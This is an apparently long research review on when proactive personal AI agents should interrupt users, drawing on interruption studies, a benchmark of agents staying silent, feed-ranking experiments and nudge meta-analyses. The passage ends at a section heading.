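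A system that estimated *c* from how quickly people finished their own emails would have treated interruptions as helpful. Questions about personnel, which related to the task, were about as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs. This is evidence against assuming that a message about the user's current task does little harm. The sessions were too short to show whether people get used to such interruptions over weeks or wear out. The pattern is also uncertain, because *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports longer task times and no effect on stress, whereas this experiment found shorter times and more stress.

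Timing within a task seems to matter too. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey, in which interruptions at random moments increased time pressure, effort and frustration. People interrupted only between tasks avoided these effects. This is a reason for an agent to hold a message for a few minutes until the user closes a document, if it can detect that.

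Two field experiments tested what happens when people get their messages less often. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, had 124 adults spend one week checking email only three times a day with alerts off, and another week checking as often as they could with alerts on. The researchers randomly assigned which week came first. People reported checking 4.7 times a day in the restricted week and 12.5 times in the other. They received and answered about the same number of emails in both weeks.

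Their daily stress was lower in the restricted week, at 1.46 compared with 1.55 on a scale from zero to four. The effect size was 0.37; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. But at the end of each week, participants remembered the two weeks as equally stressful, and they felt equally productive in both. Kushlev and Dunn tested many outcomes and warned that the stress result could be due to chance. They also recruited people who felt overwhelmed by email and were free to check it less, so the findings apply better to the lecturer than to a stockbroker.

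An experiment by Fitz and colleagues comes closest to testing a daily brief. Over two weeks, 237 smartphone owners in India received their notifications in one of four ways: as usual, in hourly batches, in three daily batches (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. They could still open any app to check for messages. The table compares the three changed schedules with ordinary notifications.

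| Schedule | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three batches a day | Attention (effect size 0.65), stress (0.56), perceived productivity (0.58), sense of control over the phone (0.58) | Feeling of missing important notifications (0.68) |
| Hourly batches | Fewer felt interruptions (0.43) | No clear change |
| No notifications | Fewer felt interruptions (0.74) | Anxiety (0.56), feeling of missing important notifications (0.53) |

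People who received no notifications did not concentrate any better than people who received them as usual. Fitz and colleagues suspect that worry about missing something used up the attention that silence had freed. So an agent that stays silent can also distract people, at least those who don't trust it to speak up when something matters. Hourly batches had almost no benefit, which suggests that a regular schedule isn't enough if messages still come often.

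These results are encouraging for briefs, but nearly a third of the people who began the study did not finish it, and most outcomes were self-reported. The batches also held back everything, urgent or not. An agent that sends a brief and interrupts only for urgent matters might keep the benefits and reduce the worry about missing something, but neither field experiment tested this.

Users' feedback may not reveal much of this. Several weeks later, the participants in India reported no awareness of the effects that their daily answers had shown. Similarly, the Canadian researchers' participants did not remember the calmer week as calmer. If an agent asks once a month whether it interrupts too often, users could answer sincerely and still miss what happened from day to day.

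### Proactive help for programmers

Programming suits proactive assistants because the code on the screen shows much of what the user is trying to do. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a chat assistant that read a programmer's code, error output and earlier questions, and offered suggestions unasked. In a randomised experiment, programmers completed 12% to 18% more tasks with proactive versions of this assistant than with an ordinary chat assistant that waited for questions.

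A version that made suggestions more often still raised output, but the share of its users who preferred it to the ordinary assistant was only half as large. A company that measured only completed tasks would have seen little reason to make fewer suggestions. Users may have been right to dislike this version if the interruptions burdened them in ways the task count didn't measure, as in Mark's experiment, or they may have undervalued help that worked.

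The assistant's design also shows that the designer partly controls *c*. Each suggestion first appeared in the chat panel as a single sentence, such as a description of a bug fix, and the programmer could open it to see the code, preview the change or ignore it. Horvitz and colleagues had similarly argued that an email alert that covers the user's work until she dismisses it disrupts her more than one that fades by itself. The designer of a personal agent that texts its user has less control over this, since the phone controls how intrusive the alert is.

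The results probably don't carry over directly to mail and calendars. A programmer can often tell within seconds whether a suggested fix works, but the lecturer may need several minutes to find out whether an alert about a colleague's grant application requires her to do anything. The agent also can't see her draft comments if she is writing them on paper.

### Testing whether agents can stay silent

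Older tests graded assistants' answers to requests, so they couldn't show whether an assistant would speak needlessly. Newer benchmarks include moments when the right response is to send no message.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) created 200 simulated users from anonymised records of more than a million social media actions, and used a language model to fill in their messages, chats and calendars. In the proactive tests, an agent receives one user's records up to a certain moment and must decide whether to send a short message. It gets no request and no hint about what to look for.

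Sometimes the agent has a good reason to interrupt, such as when a close friend's message has gone unanswered, or when the user asks about a train to Newark but the calendar shows a flight from JFK. At other times the records contain nothing worth an interruption, or they include a recent bereavement or illness that the agent should not bring up. The scores below are percentages for four of the six kinds of test.

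| Model and setup | Nothing to report: stay silent | Sensitive event: stay silent | Friend's unanswered message: mention it | Possible mistake: warn if real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole history in the prompt | 47.2 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, searching files | 42.5 | 32.4 | 38.7 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, whole history in the prompt | 85.2 | 61.1 | 54.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, searching files | 89.4 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 10.4 |
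| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, searching files | 79.1 | 47.7 | 54.9 | 8.3 |

A program that never sent anything would get full marks in the first two columns, so high scores there are weak evidence on their own. Jiang and colleagues found that both Claude setups often stayed silent when the benchmark expected a message. But they can't have done well only by staying silent, because they and Gemini also beat GPT-5.5 at mentioning a friend's message. In those tests, they were better than GPT-5.5 at telling when to speak and when to stay silent.

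Messages about the sensitive events can cause distress, which Horvitz's formula can include in *c* but his examples did not. A message about a user's miscarriage might take ten seconds to read but upset her for the rest of the day. In such cases, *c* depends more on the subject of the message than on what the user is doing.

Every setup did badly at warning about mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored only 12.5% even with the whole history in its prompt, so access to the records does not seem to be the main obstacle. The agent has to notice that two facts from different apps conflict and judge whether the conflict is a mistake or a change of plan. Some of these tests contain no real problem, so a low score can reflect false alarms as well as missed warnings. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the test and may do better.

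The researchers, not the users, decided what counted as a good reason to interrupt. Some users might have wanted a reminder, about the cello for example, even when the researchers saw nothing in their records worth interrupting them for.

The scores for silence are important because an agent that runs all day has nothing useful to say most of the time. Suppose the lecturer's agent checks her records 48 times a day, and there is something worth mentioning at two of those checks. If Opus 4.8's rates applied to her, and both useful items were as easy to spot as a friend's unanswered message, the agent would send her about one wanted message and five unwanted ones a day. At the rates of GPT-5.5 in Codex, it would send her less than one wanted message and about 26 unwanted ones.

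Under the original rule, if each interruption takes five minutes of her time and each useful message saves her an hour, the first agent is worth having, because roughly 18% of its messages are wanted and the threshold is 8.3%. If a useful message saves only fifteen minutes, the threshold rises to 33% and the agent takes more of her time than it saves. The second agent isn't worth having in either case, since only about 3% of its messages are wanted.

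An agent that checked less often would send fewer unwanted messages even with the same model, but one that checked every four hours could easily have missed the change to the three o'clock meeting. An agent that woke only when new mail arrived or the calendar changed would catch that change and avoid many of the checks that find nothing. But if neither happened all day, it would not wake to ask about the chapter.

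## What happened when recommender systems were built to hold attention?

Recommender systems were choosing and ordering the posts, videos and products people see online long before personal agents began to send briefs. Most large social media platforms now rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter switched to this method in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Researchers have since run experiments with thousands of users, so we know far more about the effects of feeds than about the effects of personal agents.

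### How a feed ranker works

Twitter, now called X, has about 42 million daily users, who write some 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). A platform of this kind removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user, and ranks them. To rank them, it predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten, including reposting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes. The core of the score is a weighted sum:

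score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted chance of one action and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. The post with the highest score comes first. Real systems often add hundreds of further terms, but the weights matter a great deal even in this simple form. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. In an example with invented chances, the lecturer has a 20% chance of liking a friend's garden photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. At weights of 1 and 27, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.135 = 0.335. The lecturer has only a 2% chance of liking a stranger's sneer at university teachers but a 3% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 and comes first.

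Recommender systems built to hold attention keep people on the platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users' time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed for years, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

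But people act on posts for different reasons, and the ranker records only the action. The lecturer might reply to the sneer because it annoyed her. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They had a language model label the values posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15.

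Likes and reposts matched users' values, but replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. This is consistent with the idea that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. But the evidence is thin, because only 149 people supplied usable engagement data and the researchers did not test the cause. In a second study, the overall mismatch appeared again for Democrats, but Republicans had a very slight match instead.

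### Chips, salad and the two selves

A platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

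Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self weighs each item against what else she could be doing. The impulsive self simply takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
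- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

A session has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her *W* because she could have been doing something better. So

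session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. The following numbers are invented, with *W* set at 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
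| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more again | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

In the second and third rows, sessions have grown from five items to six. The user is better off in one case and worse off in the other, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell the two cases apart. If the platform keeps raising *p*, her engagement climbs until she abruptly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who quit "cold turkey" are often among the heaviest users.

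Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since a gripping documentary may please both selves. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that *p* rises. In the example, the user's net value then increases from 2.5 to 3.5 as sessions grow to six items, but falls to zero by eleven. To serve the user best, the platform would have to stop lengthening sessions about halfway, but its engagement data don't show where that point is.

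Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other data that could show whether people stay on a platform on impulse or because they value it. A platform can ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether those who stay longest are also the most satisfied. It can count how many people come back as well as how long they stay. It can also insert a break, because someone who leaves at the first pause was probably there on impulse. These tests all rely on the assumption that what users want on reflection is what they really want. That is reasonable for someone scrolling at two in the morning, but the lecturer might decide on reflection that her habit of answering students was right.

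### How much use do people regret?

The best estimate comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they measured how much about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which participants cut their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So part of the use was habit, which weakened when people used the apps less.

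Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own phones, with any change taking effect the next day. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict their own use if that use simply reveals their preferences.

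Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure is less certain than the 22 minutes they observed, because it depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. In a June 2026 policy brief, they estimated that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred for 13%. About two-fifths of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

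According to the brief, overuse costs the average user about $4.62 every three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. That is less than the estimated yearly value that a single platform gives its American users, which ranges from $50 billion to over $300 billion. In Kleinberg's model, most people fall in the middle rows of the table, because they use platforms more than they would choose to but still gain overall. The data are from the first months of the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds, so the current figure could well be different.

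### Ranking by what people say they want

If behaviour is a misleading guide to what users want, a platform could rank posts by what users say they want instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two approaches on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users rated all of these in random order, without knowing which list a tweet came from.

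The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading these tweets. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users rated the engagement ranking's choices very slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06), but rated its political choices lower (−0.18).

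Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user, with the ten tweets out of about twenty that the user most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and it made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from leaving out tweets from the other political side. The list therefore had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the opposing side as before.

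A small change to the ranking fixed much of this. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply, and the list didn't include more tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions were simulations with a tiny pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that users would be glad to read.

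### Changing live feeds

Two experiments altered the feeds people were actually using. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved the flagged posts down the feed or added more of them.

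On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years. The anger and sadness people reported while scrolling also changed, but those effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

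The cleaner feed seems to have reduced use of X, although the 2024 paper reported no significant change in engagement. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, people with the cleaner feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but responded at a slightly higher rate to the posts they saw.

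*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people. Some rankers promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added news from reliable sources, or posts that people in both parties would probably value.

Taken together, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing the time people spent there. These changes are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues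 expect bigger effects if a platform changed the feed for everyone, which is plausible but untested.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the ranker that added news and one that showed politicians and groups taking unexpected positions. The ranker that added news reduced polarization the most. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did nearly as well without a clear drop in experience, so reducing polarization and keeping users satisfied can sometimes go together. But reducing polarization was the researchers' goal, and nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted help with it.

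### Surveys, quality scores and buttons

Cunningham and colleagues recorded the results of many of the less drastic remedies that platforms have tried. One is to score each post for quality, regardless of who sees it. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse and removed most quality scores from some users' rankings. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Tests before a launch usually last one to two weeks, and a company that judged either change by such a test would probably have made the wrong choice.

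Another remedy is to ask people about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding such predictions to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. But one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers. The wording of the question also changes the results, and most people give a post four or five out of five whatever they think of it.

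On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use the buttons that let them correct their feed. Default settings matter much more. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but rare feedback can still be informative. When Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small X that dismisses a post and used that model in ranking, posts scored 3.3% higher on "worth your time" and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

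The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's controls in 2022 with data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* found that the controls had only a small effect. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Some unwanted videos returned after a while, and one participant complained of having to "routinely" prune them. In Mozilla's survey, 39% of respondents said the controls had changed nothing and 28% said they had worked, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. People who volunteer for such a study may be unusually annoyed with YouTube, but that doesn't explain why "Not interested" prevented so few unwanted recommendations.

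### The case for engagement signals

Despite these findings, platforms have good reasons to rank posts by users' behaviour. Behaviour provides far more data than surveys, requires no effort from users, and covers every post, including those nobody would bother to rate. Switching to chronological order would not necessarily serve people better. In Milli's experiment, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. On Facebook in 2020, chronological feeds contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources than ranked feeds, partly because the ranking also used quality scores.

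Stated preferences can also be aspirational. Someone who asks for long articles on climate policy may be describing the reader she would like to be, and a feed built on that request would bore her. Tracking what people actually do corrects for this, but some actions are more informative than others. Staff at the workshop had found that actions that take effort or intent, such as saving a post or writing a long comment, predict better than clicks whether somebody will keep using the platform. In 2012 YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back.

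This is a strong argument against ignoring behaviour, but a weaker one for ranking by it alone. Return visits are a form of engagement, and the habits that Allcott and colleagues measured also bring people back. The time limits in their experiment are harder to dismiss as aspiration than survey answers, because people kept them for twelve weeks when they could have removed them by the next day.

### What carries over to a personal agent

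When ChatGPT Pulse appeared, Platformer called it "a new feed to scroll" and asked whether that sounded familiar. Its cards resembled a feed, but there were a limited number of them, which matters in Kleinberg's model. After a five-item brief, the impulsive self has nothing more to consume. A short list is also less likely to include an item that draws the impulsive self in. If each item has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five items and 88% with twenty.

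An agent that texts its user loses part of this advantage. In the model, the reflective self protects the user by deciding whether to visit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site bypasses that decision, because people come across it without looking for it. A text from an agent arrives the same way. If the text ends with an offer to look into something else, the list no longer has a fixed end either.

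Ranking mistakes also matter more in a short list. Piccardi's participants could still find the demoted posts by scrolling. The lecturer would have to go back to her inbox to find the sixth item, which is the work her agent is meant to save her. She might not notice that anything was missing, since three-quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no difference in feeds they read every day.

The warning about using behaviour as a proxy probably applies to personal agents almost unchanged. If a quarrelsome colleague copies the lecturer into an argument about room bookings and she always answers within minutes, an agent that learned from her replies would put the argument at the top of her brief, much as the ranker put the sneer above the garden photo. The platforms' experience with short tests should apply too. A brief full of quick, satisfying tasks could do well for its first two weeks but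 leave the book no further along after six months.

An agent offers a better remedy than a feed does because its user can explain what she wants in her own words. She can say that room bookings never matter and that reviewers' criticism always does, which she couldn't express with any button on YouTube. Participants at Cunningham's workshop hoped that generative AI would make such control possible, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. An agent can get around this by asking the user one short question at a suitable moment, though this interrupts her. It would still face the side effect that Milli and colleagues found. If the lecturer asks for less negative mail in the morning, the agent may drop the reviewer's criticism of her second chapter, which she needs to read before she writes the third.

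The polarization figures are weak evidence about agents, because they concern political posts by people competing for a large audience, and most of the lecturer's mail is from people who want something from her in particular. The feed experiments also did not test the effects of an agent's actions. If a feed misjudges the lecturer's interest in the room bookings, she loses a few minutes. An agent that makes the same mistake may offer her a finished reply, and if she approves it with a tap, she joins the argument and will get more mail about it the next day.

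## Do nudges and productivity coaching change what people do?

An agent that puts the lecturer's book chapter at the top of her brief achieves little unless she then spends her morning differently. Governments and software designers have tried for years to change people's behaviour with letters, text messages, browser extensions and chatbots, and researchers have tested many of these attempts in randomised trials. Most of the trials used cruder software than today's agents, but they show how people respond to reminders and for how long.

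### The size of a typical nudge

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, estimated that nudges change behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, the average person who is nudged would do more of the encouraged behaviour than about 67% of people who aren't. The estimate draws on 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). It may be too high, because researchers may not write up trials of nudges that fail, and journals may reject the ones they do. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias and called it moderate.

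In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged the publication bias severe and corrected for it using several models. Some of the models estimate how much a study's chance of publication depends on its result, then adjust for the results that seem to be missing. Others use the fact that less precise studies tend to report larger effects to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. The researchers then averaged the estimates from all the models, giving most weight to the models that predicted the data best.

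The table shows the effects in standard deviations. "Information" nudges include telling people what their neighbours do. "Structure" nudges change the options themselves, for instance by setting a default or reducing the effort an option takes. "Assistance" nudges include reminders. Where a study had several results, the last column uses only the most precise one.

| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results |
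|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For all nudges together, the data fit a small average effect about as well as no effect, and the most precise results fit a small effect about three times better than none. The evidence against an average effect is much stronger for information nudges, and fairly strong for assistance nudges. Results also vary a lot within nearly every group, so some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data much less favourably than Mertens did. The blog Data Colada criticised meta-analysis in general, using the Mertens paper as a typical example.

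The dispute continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reported a similar null result for climate measures in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. František Bartoš worked on both this paper and the 2022 correction, so it isn't a fully independent check.

### Trials that nobody could leave out

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the results of every trial run by two American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas in government services. They compared these results with those of trials published in academic journals. Every trial measured whether people did a particular thing, such as getting a vaccine or keeping an appointment.

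| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | about 23 million |
| People receiving each nudge (median) | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial would detect four times in five | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Sample sizes explain much of the gap. In an academic trial of typical size, the measured effect must be at least about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials will find nothing significant, and the few that do will overstate the effect at least threefold. When mainly those few are published, the average published effect is far too high, even if every researcher reports the results honestly.

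DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in the working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of publication. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, an estimate so uncertain that the true figure could easily match the nudge units' 1.4. The working paper concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to publication bias and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people in person or changed how choices were laid out, whereas the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

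The two papers' estimates are close, even though one reports no evidence that nudges work and the other reports a highly significant effect. Raising the share of people who act from 17.2% to 18.6% amounts to about 0.05 standard deviations, and Maier's corrected average was 0.04. Trials with millions of participants can establish an effect that small, but a collection of smaller, selectively published studies can't.

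An effect of 1.4 percentage points means that about one person in seventy does something they would not otherwise have done. This can be excellent value for a government, because a better letter costs almost nothing extra to send. A reminder from a personal agent also uses up its user's attention. If a reminder has a 1.4% chance of getting the lecturer to start a task, and starting is worth an hour of her time, the reminder is worth about fifty seconds. That could justify a line in the morning brief, but not a separate interruption that takes five minutes.

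An agent might influence people more than the government letters did because it knows more about its user. It can also change defaults and the effort a task takes, which the nudge units could seldom do. DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed defaults, and they think their estimate of 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can achieve. Defaults can have very large effects, as they did when Meta hid like counts. So if the lecturer's agent drafts replies or blocks out time in her calendar, this will probably steer her more than its reminders do.

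According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people are more susceptible to a nudge if they already wanted the option it favours, but telling them about the nudge doesn't change how well it works. If that holds for agents, providers could tell users how the agent is nudging them without making the nudges much less effective. A reminder to practise the cello should also work better on the lecturer than a suggestion to order a costume she had never thought of.

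### How the effect of a reminder fades

The nudge units' trials can't show whether a daily reminder still works after a month. HeartSteps, a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to walk, provides some evidence. For six weeks, it could send each of 44 volunteers up to five suggestions a day, at set times such as lunchtime or the evening commute.

The researchers used a micro-randomised design, which *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to receive suggestions or not. HeartSteps randomised again at each of the five moments, provided the person was available. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) reports that HeartSteps had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a break from sitting, and a 40% chance of sending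 nothing. The main outcome was the number of steps a wristband counted over the next thirty minutes.

With 44 people, five moments a day and 42 days, the design allows up to 9,240 random choices, so a small group can provide a lot of information. It also lets researchers calculate the effect separately for each stage of the trial:

effect on day t = average steps after a suggestion on day t − average steps after no suggestion on day t

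At the start of the six-week study, a suggestion to walk roughly doubled the number of steps people took in the next half hour, adding 271. Averaged over all six weeks, it added only 59 steps, or 24%. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

If the effect had declined in a straight line, it would have reached zero towards the end of the fourth week and then turned negative. It could also have dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. The purpose of the 2024 analysis was to determine the shape of the decline. The effect may have declined because people got used to the suggestions or found them a burden. In DIAMANTE, a six-week trial of motivational texts for students, the texts also raised daily steps by less as time went on, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*.

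The half-hour outcome also misses what economists call substitution. Someone who walks at lunch because the app suggested it may then skip an evening walk. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) finds that nudges often do less at scale than researchers had expected, then examines substitution and people's initial motivation. An agent's logs could have the same problem. If the lecturer opens her chapter ten minutes after a reminder, the reminder looks effective, but she might have opened it at eleven anyway.

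### Tools that people weaken or abandon

A tool that varies what it does might be harder to ignore. *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) tested this with HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Users pick the sites, and HabitLab makes them less tempting, for example by showing a timer, hiding the news feed or making users wait ten seconds.

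In the first experiment, 217 new users alternated between two versions of HabitLab, in blocks of one to seven days. One version used the same intervention on every visit to a site, and the other picked one at random each time. The fixed intervention quickly became less effective, with time on the site rising by about 25% for each additional day that users had seen it. That rate comes from only 124 daily records and could not have continued for long. People typically spent 96 seconds a day on a site with random interventions and 146 with a fixed one, a difference of 34%.

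Rotation also made more people quit. After a week, 68% of those who began with a fixed intervention were still using HabitLab, compared with 39% of those who began with rotation. A company that looked only at its remaining users would see the 34% improvement but not the users it had lost.

The experiment had no group without an intervention, so it can't show which version saved more time overall. If people who quit return to their old habits, the answer depends on how long they would spend on a site without HabitLab. At three minutes a day, rotation saves about 3,300 seconds a day after a week for every hundred people who started, and the fixed version saves about 2,300. At five minutes a day, rotation saves about 8,000 seconds and the fixed version about 10,500.

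A second, ten-week experiment compared users who had one intervention per site switched on by default with users who had half or all of the standard set. Those with the full set dropped out at about twice the rate of those with one. The analysis included only 91 of the 409 participants, because most of the others had changed the settings. 78% of participants changed them, usually while setting up the extension, whereas hardly anyone uses the feed controls on social media. HabitLab's users had sought out such a tool, so they may be unusually keen on settings, but asking people during setup probably helps too.

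Of the 751 users who gave a reason for leaving HabitLab, 36% found the interventions annoying and 33% said it didn't feel effective. Kovacs and colleagues then told people that they might see something different on each visit, and in one version let them reject a new intervention as soon as it appeared. This cut dropout by more than half, and 80% of new users were still active after a week. An agent could easily do the same by telling the lecturer that today's brief has a new format and offering to switch back.

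Some people keep a tool but weaken it. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs et al., 2021) analysed the logs of more than 8,000 HabitLab users. Users typically started with demanding interventions and moved to easier ones. By their 200th choice, 73% of long-term users chose no intervention. But when users could decide how soon HabitLab would ask again, they most often picked their next visit.

An agent that learned from these users' choices would conclude that they no longer wanted help, although they apparently expected to want it again almost immediately. The timing of the choice may partly explain this mismatch. HabitLab let people switch off an intervention just as they were about to open Facebook. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people had to wait until the next day for a looser time limit, and most kept their limits. The two groups differed in other ways, so this is only a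 hint that a delay helps people keep to their plans. If the lecturer asks for two hours without messages each morning, her agent could offer to delay any later change to that request until the next day.

### An agent for focus at work

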